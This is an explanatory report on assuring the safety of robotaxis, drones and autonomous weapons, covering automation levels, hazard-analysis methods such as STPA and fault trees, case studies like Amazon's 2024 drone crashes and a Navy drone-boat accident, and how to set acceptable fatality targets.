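# Assuring the safety of autonomous vehicles, drones and weapon systems that carry munitions

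## What these systems are and what it means to assure them

Autonomous vehicles, drones and weapons are machines that sense their surroundings and act with little or no human direction. A robotaxi carries passengers across a city with nobody in the driver's seat. An air-defence battery, once its crew has switched it on, can identify incoming missiles and fire at them. Assurance is confidence that such a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use, with a justification that others can inspect. Engineers have long had methods for assuring aircraft and cars, but they developed them for machines whose behaviour was specified line by line. Newer machines learn much of their behaviour from examples. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report by specialists in software verification and robotics, calls the assurance of autonomous systems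 an unresolved issue.

### Four kinds of system

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a large robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars use an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human driver. Unnamed sources said the company had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. The service gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September.

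China has fleets of similar size. Baidu's Apollo Go covered 30 cities and had logged over 390 million kilometres of automated driving by the end of October, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Its rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and planned to have 3,500 by December, according to am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*. Goldman Sachs put the world's commercial fleet at roughly 7,000 in 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026), and Waymo and Pony.ai together had nearly that many vehicles by the autumn of 2026.

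There are far fewer driverless trucks. Aurora, an American company, hauls freight on US highways with nobody behind the wheel. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the company forecast it would have 200 such trucks running by the end of 2026. Aurora's finance chief told investors to expect 1,000 by the end of 2027, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*.

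In one of the case studies that Farrell and colleagues collected, engineers worked on a small drone that inspects underground mines so that people don't have to enter them. Satellite positioning does not reach underground, and the radio link may drop. If something fails, the drone has to retrace its path and land. It could hit the mine's infrastructure or a person on the way, and at worst it could start a fire or explosion.

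A count of drones is less informative than a count of robotaxis, because a pilot may fly one drone by hand while software flies an identical one. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) judges that cheap semi-autonomous drones are reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East, but adds that drone autonomy still needs significant involvement from pilots. A count of military drones would therefore greatly overstate the number that fight on their own.

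Weapons with autonomous functions include air-defence batteries and loitering munitions. A munition is an explosive or other destructive item. A system can carry or release munitions, or it can be one itself. A loitering munition is itself a munition because it is a small aircraft with a warhead inside. It circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target.

On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, along with an interim effort, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it, Military Times reported. The command is due by 1 October 2027 but is still a concept. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the president can create the command under existing law but must notify Congress, and that the budget powers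 the Pentagon has in mind may need new legislation. The Pentagon's plan for choosing systems matters for assurance because it would make combat part of the test programme. The project's two leaders wrote on 19 October that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

### Who drives, and where

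Automation in road vehicles is usually described using six levels, which SAE International, an engineering society, defines in its standard J3016. The levels set out how a person and a machine divide the driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or brakes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
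| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in its operating conditions | May look away, but takes over on request |
| 4 | Does the whole task and its own fallback in its operating conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | The same, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

Fallback is what the system does when it can no longer continue safely, such as pulling over. Automated driving systems start at Level 3, and products below that level assist a human driver. Global Times quoted a Chinese official as saying that 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles in China had Level 2 functions by July 2026. Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat are Level 4.

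The maker declares a system's automation level from what it designed the system to do, so a higher level does not show that the system is safe. A Level 4 system that performs badly is still Level 4. The level also does not specify the "operational design domain", which is the standards' term for the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system may run. These conditions can be narrowed at short notice. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after some of them drove into construction zones. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market where it had offered them. The cars were still Level 4 after these changes, so any claim that they are safe has to name the roads it covers.

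Weapons have a different vocabulary, based on how targets are chosen. The US definitions come from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs the development and use of these weapons. A remotely operated platform has an operator who actively controls it from elsewhere. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if a crew can watch it and call off an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the human as "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

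A weapon's class depends on its instructions as much as on its hardware. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition. If a pilot steers it by video all the way, it is remotely operated. If the operator marks a particular column of tanks and software handles the tracking and the dive, it is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model within a ten-kilometre square, it is autonomous, because the directive counts a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank, as a "specific target group". "Fire and forget" homing missiles count as semi-autonomous only if crews fire them so that the chosen target is, as far as possible, the only one in view when the seeker switches on.

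### Checking the system and checking the requirement

Assurance draws on both verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the system meets its written requirements, while validation means checking whether those requirements, and the system built to them, do what is needed in the real world.

The mine drone shows the difference. Suppose it is required to retrace its path and land when it loses its radio link. Engineers can verify this by cutting the link on a hundred laboratory flights and measuring where the drone lands. It may pass every time and still be unsafe in the mine, where a driver could park a loader across the tunnel after the drone has flown in. The requirement was wrong, and checking the drone against it would not have revealed that. Farrell and colleagues describe a milder real case, a robotic gripper for catching space debris, where requirements that looked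 satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

Assurance requires test results and an argument, usually a safety case, that links the evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe in its operating conditions.

### Why the older certification falls short

Software in airliners follows a standard called DO-178C, and electronics in cars follow ISO 26262. The two differ considerably in detail, but under both, engineers write requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and account for anything they can't trace. This method has a very good record, but it assumes that someone can write the requirements in full, that each piece of code implements one of them, and that the environment has known bounds.

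Even a simple safety rule can assume that a vehicle has a human driver. US regulations required a truck driver who stopped on a highway shoulder to set out triangles around the vehicle to warn approaching traffic. A driverless truck has nobody to place them. Land Line reported that the federal regulator granted an exemption in 2026 for warning beacons on the cab, over the objections of truck safety groups and an association of owner-operators.

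The requirement "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" is incomplete without a definition of "pedestrian". The definition must include a man on crutches, a child in a dinosaur costume, and a road worker of whom only a helmet shows above a barrier, but exclude a life-size photograph of a runner on the back of a bus. No engineer can finish this list, so engineers use a neural network. They show it a great many labelled pictures, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The pictures take the place of the written requirement. If they include no one on crutches, the specification has a gap that nobody can find by reading, because it isn't written down.

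Inspectors also cannot trace a network's behaviour to particular lines of code. In ordinary code, an inspector can point to the line that closes a valve when the pressure passes a limit. A network has no such line for recognising crutches. It has millions of weights, all of which may contribute a little to each answer, and changing a few of them to repair one mistake can cause others. Coverage testing is no longer meaningful either. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C calls for tests that exercise every statement and every decision in the code. A network runs the same short stretch of arithmetic on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty car park exercises nearly all of the code without showing how the network handles pedestrians.

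The environment is harder to bound for a system that relies on camera images than for a brake controller, which reads a few wheel speeds, each within a physically limited range. One colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about six million numbers. Engineers cannot list all the possible images or predict which ones a camera will capture on a street next year, when people may be riding a new kind of scooter.

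The requirement could be written as a statistic, for example that the network must find 99.9 percent of pedestrians in a large set of test images. Developers do set targets of this sort, and they can be tested, but they don't show how often the network will miss the same pedestrian several times in a row. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the network misses a pedestrian in one picture out of a thousand. Five consecutive pictures of a woman in a grey coat against a grey wall are almost the same, so a network that misses her in one will probably miss her in all five. In the worst case, the chance of missing her for half a second stays near one in a thousand, whereas it would be one in a thousand million million if the misses were independent. At 50 km/h the car covers about seven metres in that time. The statistic also applies on the road only if the test images resemble the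 street, a validation question that never arose at this scale under the old procedure.

Some designs have no separate component to which such a requirement could apply. Tesla develops its driving software with an "end-to-end" network trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Such a system need not contain a separate pedestrian detector.

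The older standards still suit the brakes, the steering and any other component whose rules an engineer can write out. Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off between explicit, rule-based decision-making, which is often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned components, which usually scale better to messy problems. They also acknowledge that many of the difficulties they list apply to conventional systems too, but become more serious when a machine makes decisions with little human oversight.

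### Where harm comes from

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Systems enter hazardous states in different ways, which require different remedies.

A part may fail. For example, a camera may stop working, a motor may seize, or a bit may flip in a memory chip. Such failures are central to ISO 26262, and the remedies are long-established. Engineers use more reliable parts, add spares, and provide a fallback in case those fail too.

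A system can also fail when every part works, because its design is inadequate for the conditions it meets. The construction-zone incidents in California seem to be examples. On 5 November 2026, Kelety reported, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the state had recorded similar incidents in May. Nothing in the regulator's account suggests a failed sensor, and that three cars made the same mistake in one incident suggests a flaw in their shared design, which spare parts would not have fixed. Waymo had already paused freeway service in San Francisco and Los Angeles in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Carmakers have a separate standard for this kind of inadequacy, ISO 21448.

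Harm can also come from unforeseen interactions between the system and the people or machines around it. The day after the construction-zone incident, highway patrol officers near San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them, and a Waymo car tried to get past. "But, many times, it can't understand context", Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said of automated vehicles in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). This case could also be classed as inadequate design, since the line between the two categories isn't sharp. Fleets give a clearer example. After many Apollo Go cars halted abnormally in Wuhan in late March 2026, the service suspended commercial rides across the city, 虎嗅网 reported. Whatever caused the halts, stopping when in doubt is a nuisance when one robotaxi does it but can be a larger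 problem when many do it at once.

The Department of Defense's definition of "failure" lists malfunctions, coding errors, faulty interaction between humans and machines, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations together, without dividing them into categories.

### What civil and military systems share

Self-driving cars and weapons pose largely the same engineering problem. A network that recognises tanks has the same gaps as one that recognises pedestrians, and a weapon can cause harm in all the ways just described. The first difference is purpose. Any injury counts against a robotaxi, but weapons exist to cause harm, so assurance aims to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense adds that reducing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk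 by never engaging targets". Designers can usually make a car somewhat safer by making it more cautious, but an air-defence battery that holds its fire leaves the people it protects exposed to the incoming missile.

Unlike the hazards a car meets on the road, an opponent will study a weapon's software and respond with decoys, jamming or false signals, so a good record in one campaign is weak evidence about the next. Weapons also have no record of ordinary use comparable to that of driverless cars. Waymo can compare its crash rate over 271.3 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same places, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) summarises its figures.

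Outsiders also see much less of the evidence on military systems. California publishes Waymo's ride counts and announced the company's freeway ban to the press. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior US defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons or is doing so. Congress has, however, required an annual report on their approval and deployment through 2029. Information on road vehicles can also be limited, and the Truck Safety Coalition complained of a "scarcity of information" when it opposed the exemption for driverless trucks. But a road regulator that doubts a company's evidence can publicly take its cars off the freeway, while most of that scrutiny for weapons has to happen inside the government. Even Steckler, who wants the Pentagon to adopt autonomous drones faster, warns that gutting its testing capacity could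 endanger soldiers' lives.

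## Finding the hazards in a system of interacting parts

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Engineers use the results to decide what the design must do and, later, what to test. If they overlook a hazard, the design probably won't guard against it, and testers will find it only by luck.

### From losses to constraints

Engineers start by writing down the operating conditions, which for the mine-inspection drone include tunnels without satellite positioning, a radio link that may drop, and people on foot. Then they list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured miner or a fire, and work back to the hazards that could lead to them. Flying too close to a surface is a hazard rather than a loss, because nothing has happened yet and the drone can still back away. Farrell and colleagues count this, hitting the mine's infrastructure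 and starting a fire all as hazards, but it is more useful to list a fire separately as a loss.

Engineers next trace how the drone could get too close to a wall. Its distance sensor might fail, dust might hide the wall, or the software might plan a route right beside it. They then write a constraint that covers all of these causes, such as "the drone must stay at least 1 metre from every surface".

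A constraint becomes useful once designers can calculate with it. Suppose a drone flies at 3 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 0.6 metres before it starts to brake and 2.25 metres while braking. With a 1-metre safety margin, it has to detect a wall ahead from 3.85 metres away. If the sensor can't detect the wall from that far away through dust, the drone must fly more slowly. At 1 metre per second, the required detection distance falls to 1.45 metres, including the same margin.

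*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar order of work. Engineers define the operating context, then look for hazardous scenarios in the system's interactions with its surroundings and in the decisions it makes. They consider failures of the design's own parts only at the sixth of eight stages. The guidance also requires an argument that the list of hazards is complete and correct, and an analysis of what happens when the system leaves its operating conditions or a person takes over. It covers one system at a time and leaves out the additional hazards of several systems working together.

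### Choosing a method

The oldest methods examine how individual parts can fail. In a failure modes analysis, an engineer lists every part, every way it can fail, and the effect on the whole system. A drone's distance sensor might send nothing, or it might freeze and keep sending its last reading. The frozen reading is worse, because the drone keeps flying as if a nearby wall were still far away. The work is slow because a circuit board with 400 components and three failure modes each needs 1,200 entries. It is worth the effort for hardware whose failure modes are well known, especially where one failure could hurt someone. The analysis usually treats failures one at a time, so it tends to miss combinations of failures.

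A fault tree works backwards from a single bad event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the event is "the drone cuts its motors in flight", and the drone cuts them when two of its three landing sensors report that it is on the ground. If each sensor gives a false report on one flight in a thousand, and the errors are independent, the chance that two are wrong on the same flight is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. Engineers use fault trees for a few very serious events with known failure rates, but a mistake in a requirement has no such rate.

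ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard for failures of electronics, draws on both methods. Engineers first rate each hazardous event on how badly it could injure someone (S0 to S3), how often the car is in that situation (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). The scores are combined much as in a risk matrix to give an integrity level from A to D, with D bringing the strictest requirements. For example, losing the brakes in city traffic could kill someone (S3), and cars are in city traffic every day (E4). If most drivers could stop the car with the parking brake (C2), the level is C. A robotaxi has no driver to use the parking brake (C3), so the level for the same failure is D.

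ISO 21448 covers systems that perform badly even though every part is working. Engineers list the known weaknesses of each function and then look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that would turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. Low sun, for example, is a triggering condition for a camera that struggles with glare. Once engineers know about a triggering condition, they can improve the function or narrow the operating conditions. They also have to look for conditions that nobody has thought of, and that search has no natural end. In a 2025 account of how it tests its delivery drones, Amazon wrote that it had expected dust around Phoenix and designed for it, but still learned from flights there that dust could disturb an altitude sensor. The search is worth the effort for any system that has to perceive an open environment.

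System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe commands and interactions. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* starts from the premise that components can interact unsafely and cause an accident even when none of them has failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the work into four steps. Analysts identify losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could lead to those actions. Starting early takes little effort because analysts can work from a sketch, long before a parts list exists. STPA requires people who understand the whole system, including its operators, and it doesn't produce probabilities. It is most useful where software and several people share control, and isn't worth the time for a simple valve.

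### A drone that needs approval to release its load

One example is a drone that carries crates of medical supplies to a village cut off by a flood. It may release a crate only after a human operator approves. The losses to prevent are injury, damage to property and failure to deliver. The main hazard is a crate landing within 10 metres of a person.

The control loop has an operator, a release controller (a small computer on the drone), and a latch that holds the crate. The operator watches video from the drone and sends "approve" or "cancel". The release controller opens or closes the latch. Sensors report the drone's position and whether the crate has gone. The following table applies STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action to the command "release".

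| How the command is unsafe | What could happen | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The drone keeps the crate after approval and lacks the battery to carry it home | The drone must keep enough charge to reach a safe landing site with the crate aboard |
| Wrongly given | The latch opens without approval, or with someone below | The latch must stay locked without a valid approval for that crate and that drop point |
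| Wrong time | The latch opens early, or after the approval has gone stale | The latch may open only over the approved point and before the approval expires |
| Wrong duration | The latch closes too soon and the crate hangs from one hook, or stays open and a second crate falls | The latch must stay open until a sensor confirms that one crate has gone, then close |

The expiry time depends on how long the crate takes to fall and how quickly someone could reach the danger zone. The drone hovers at 20 metres, so a crate takes about two seconds to fall. Suppose the operator approves only when the video shows nobody within 30 metres of the drop point. A person running at 5 metres per second could cross from there to the 10-metre danger zone in four seconds. The fall takes two of those seconds, so the picture must be no more than two seconds old when the latch opens. If the video takes one second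 to arrive and the approval takes half a second to return, the operator has half a second to look and decide.

No operator can work that fast, so the engineers have to change the design. If they widen the clear circle to 60 metres, the picture can be eight seconds old and the operator has 6.5 seconds. They could also have software on the drone check the drop zone again just before release. Either way, the approval's time limit has to start when the camera takes the picture. If it started when the operator pressed the button, the system would accept an approval based on an old scene whenever the video link was slow.

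The analysts then look for ways the drone could still act on a stale approval. A radio might store the message and deliver it late. The drone might restart and reload an old approval from memory, or move to another drop point with the first approval still active. The release controller acts on its record of the situation, called its process model in STPA, and that record can be wrong. A train-door example in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* includes "unknown" among the possible values for the train's motion, its position and whether someone is in the doorway. The drone's process model needs an "unknown" value too. If the drone's clock disagrees with the ground station's, the age of the approval is unknown and the latch should stay locked.

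A stale command has already caused a drone to crash. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, in *AAIB investigation to Phoenix Wings Orca* (2025), traced the accident to a software bug combined with a mismatch between two pilots' controls. The safety pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm" when the drone took off. When the drone later flew within range of that controller, its motors lost power, its emergency parachute was disabled, and it fell from 60 metres.

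A weapon has a similar control loop, but the main hazard is an unintended engagement. For example, after an operator approves a vehicle as a target, it may drive away and an ambulance may take its place. The table would also need rows for the command that arms the munition and for the fuze locks that restrain it.

### Why inspection stops working

Ten components form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations don't matter, but a reviewer can't tell which do by reading each component's design separately.

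Hazards are harder to find when different suppliers build the parts. The firm that builds the drone's radio may store messages and resend them after a dropout, because its other customers don't want to lose data. The firm that writes the release software may assume that any message it receives is fresh. Both products can meet their specifications and pass their tests, and the drone can still act on an outdated approval and drop a crate.

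Redundant parts help less than the simple arithmetic suggests, because they can share a cause of failure. If 5 percent of each of the three landing sensors' false reports come from something that affects all three, such as a software error, that shared cause produces a false landing on 50 flights in a million, against three in a million from independent errors. A fourth sensor of the same kind would hardly reduce the 50. Amazon says its engineers look for and remove shared causes, such as one power source that feeds both a component and its backup. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to search for shared causes throughout the design process.

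In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed the electrical signal to the valve, and nothing measured the valve's position directly. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity.

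Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with studies of "high-reliability organisations". Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet they had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggested. The researchers credited constant training, open reporting of mistakes, overlapping checks, and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem act on it, whatever their rank.

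Neither theory is easy to test, because a defender of Perrow can say of any safe system that its accident hasn't happened yet, and the Berkeley group chose organisations that were already succeeding. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. The high-reliability theory is also harder to apply to autonomous machines, because it depends on skilled people who notice trouble and improvise, and they have no time to do so when a drone cuts its motors in flight. Designers can still apply Perrow's thesis by removing interactions and leaving more time to intervene, instead of adding another safeguard to every part.

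### The Amazon crashes of December 2024

On 16 December 2024 two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones shut down their own propellers in flight over the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, the first had dropped its package and was coming in to land when it lost power at 217 feet (66 metres). The second lost power four minutes later at 183 feet, and nobody was hurt.

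The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to a copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reported that the board told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". Accounts differ on the role of rain. Bloomberg described light rain and wrote that the update had made the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, more prone to error in rain. But in its final report the board found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

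Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when it touched the ground. It registered a landing if two of its three sensors agreed, according to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Under that rule, two working prongs would have outvoted a false lidar reading. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. A source suggested this may have been because the new model no longer had to be able to land in customers' backyards, though it still had to land at its base. Amazon called the report misleading, said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and rejected the idea that the old design would have prevented the crashes.

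The propellers did what the software commanded. In STPA terms, "cut the motors" was a control action given when it should not have been. A suitable constraint would forbid the drone from cutting its motors without two independent kinds of evidence that it is on the ground, and would apply to any new sensor or software version. Amazon describes injecting faults such as a stopped motor and a disabled flight computer in its tests, but a sensor that keeps working and reports the wrong height needs a different test.

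*Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, describes how safe designs often become unsafe when later changes break the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. Engineers therefore need to record those assumptions where anyone making a change can find them.

The crashes happened on a closed range, where Amazon says it pushes its aircraft to their limits. The company later added more sensor inputs, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved its updates on 12 March 2025. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reported that Amazon had evaluated the improvements over more than 5,000 test flights. Amazon's own figure of 5,166 appears to cover the whole MK30 test programme, so probably far fewer flights tested the new altitude sensing.

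### The Navy's drone-boat trials of 2025

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a US Navy test when the vessel accelerated, passed the boat and capsized it. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reported that the Navy command responsible blamed "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The support boat's captain went into the water but declined medical attention.

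Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The engine was in neutral, and the autonomy mode was meant to stay off until the boat was well out at sea. Then an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. Once active, the L3Harris software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object. The boat was on a tow line, presumably much shorter than that. It sped off, swerved from side to side and pulled the towboat over. It then turned back towards the captain at speed. The 80-metre rule doesn't explain the turn, and Manson writes that the reason for it remains unclear.

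Keeping 80 metres clear at sea and towing a boat out of a harbour to start a test are each sensible, but combining them created the danger. The towboat captain was in the most danger and had no control over the drone boat. Another towboat captain saved him from being hit by driving between him and the drone boat, the kind of improvisation the Berkeley researchers admired. The drone boats later got a clearer display of their current mode and a physical button that blocks accidental commands. The button is the stronger remedy because a wrong message sent from the dock can't override it.

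In a separate test in July, one drone boat stalled, and another hit its side and vaulted over the deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters obtained video of the collision, and The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) called it apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. The explanation rests on one anonymous source, but it fits the problem of suppliers with different assumptions. Like the stopped robotaxis in Wuhan, a stalled boat can become an obstacle for the rest of its fleet.

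### Signs of a poor hazard analysis

Some weaknesses are visible in the hazard analysis itself. If every hazard listed is a broken part, the analysts have probably not considered working parts that interact badly. If the calculations assume that backup parts fail independently, and nobody has looked for shared causes, the failure probabilities are too low, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. If the usual remedy is to train the operator, the analysts may have left design problems for the operator to solve.

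Reviewers should also check which activities the analysis covers. Teams tend to concentrate on the mission and neglect towing, loading, maintenance and recovery, when people are often closest to the machine. The June accident happened before the boat left the harbour. A good analysis of the tow would have listed everyone who could send the boat a command and examined whether the person beside it could stop it.

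A reviewer can also check the date of the analysis, because one older than the current software may describe a system that no longer exists. A team that removes a part should be able to show every hazard the part helped to control. The reviewer can also ask what the analysis changed. In the crate example, a few lines of arithmetic ruled out the first design. If a team analysed a complicated new machine and changed nothing as a result, it probably did the analysis after making the important decisions.

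## Deciding how safe is safe enough

Once engineers have a list of hazards, someone has to decide how rare the resulting harm must be, preferably before any evidence comes in. Suppose a company flies a delivery drone 2,000 times and it crashes twice. If the company had set a limit of one crash in 10,000 flights, the drone's crash rate is almost certainly too high. Without a limit, managers may notice that both crashes happened in high winds and persuade themselves that one in a thousand is good enough. An early target also shapes the design, because it can determine whether the drone needs a parachute.

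### The main options

The simplest target for an automated driving system is to be no more dangerous than the average human driver. People already accept that risk when they use the roads, and official statistics measure it. But the average includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers, so a system that only matches it is more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

Britain chose a stricter standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires safety principles that aim for at least the level of a careful and competent human driver. This is closer to how courts judge people, since a driver can't excuse a careless crash by pointing out that the average driver is careless too. But nobody collects statistics on careful and competent drivers, so regulators have to model one. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge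 the risk when another car cuts in, then 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 100 km/h, this driver covers about 32 metres before braking. The automated system should avoid any cut-in crash that the model driver would avoid.

British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk "as far as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose an extra sensor costs $2,000 per car, and fitting it to 4,000 cars would prevent one death over the sensors' lifetime, at a total cost of $8 million. If the regulator values a prevented death at $13 million, the company has to fit the sensor. At $6,000 per car, the total would be $24 million, and to avoid fitting the sensor the company would have to argue that this cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule has the advantage that a company can't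 stop improving once it reaches a set level of risk. But designers don't know in advance how much they will have to do, and a very dangerous machine could pass if every improvement were expensive. British regulators therefore also limit the risk that anyone may face, whatever the cost of reducing it.

Aviation sets fixed limits on how often failures may occur per flight hour. For a large airliner, regulators generally expect each type of catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Designers can divide a fixed limit among components, and it doesn't become more lenient when human performance gets worse. But someone still has to justify the number, and a limit that is strict for one kind of machine can be lax for another.

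### What the targets mean for a fleet of 4,000 cars

Fatality rates are easier to judge when converted to expected deaths. If 4,000 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, the fleet covers 200 million miles a year. If humans drove that distance, the expected number of deaths would be 2.4, assuming a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

The current US rate is somewhat lower. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, the expected figure falls to 2.2 deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates only 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, but one quarter is a poor guide to a whole year. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) separately estimates 1.12 for January to June.

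| Target | Deaths per 100 million miles | Expected deaths a year, 4,000 cars | Expected deaths a year, 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the 2025 average | 1.10 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Half the 2025 average | 0.55 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| A tenth of the 2025 average | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.1 |

Matching the national average is hard to defend as a target for robotaxis. The average includes motorcycles, old cars without modern crash protection, and rural highways, where more people die per mile than on city streets. An ordinary person driving a new car around a city would probably beat it. Half the human rate on the same kinds of road is a more reasonable minimum. A company that plans to grow should also consider the last column, because the public will probably pay more attention to 11 deaths a year than to an unchanged rate.

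Deaths must also be counted the same way on both sides of the comparison. The national rate counts each death once, even if two vehicles collided. A company that counts every death in any crash involving its cars will therefore make its fleet look worse by comparison. With so few deaths expected, one year's count can't show whether the fleet has met any of these targets.

### What the average hides

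Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that beating the average human driver is necessary but not sufficient. A fleet can reduce total deaths while increasing the danger to some people. Suppose human drivers would have had 2.2 deaths over a robotaxi fleet's yearly mileage, including 0.4 pedestrian deaths, while the robotaxis have 1.6, including 0.8 pedestrian deaths. Total deaths fall by about a quarter and passengers benefit, but deaths double among pedestrians, who did not choose to ride.

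Automated cars can also crash in ways that human drivers rarely do. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman after a human-driven car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Most human drivers who knew they had hit someone would not have moved the car. A comparison of crash totals would include this as one more injury but would not show that pulling over had made the injury worse.

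A good average safety record also does not excuse a reckless act. A person with 30 years of safe driving still faces punishment for speeding past a stopped school bus. If software does the same, every car in the fleet may do it in the same situation, and the fleet's average may look excellent until one of the cars hits a child. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have argued that the law should hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver.

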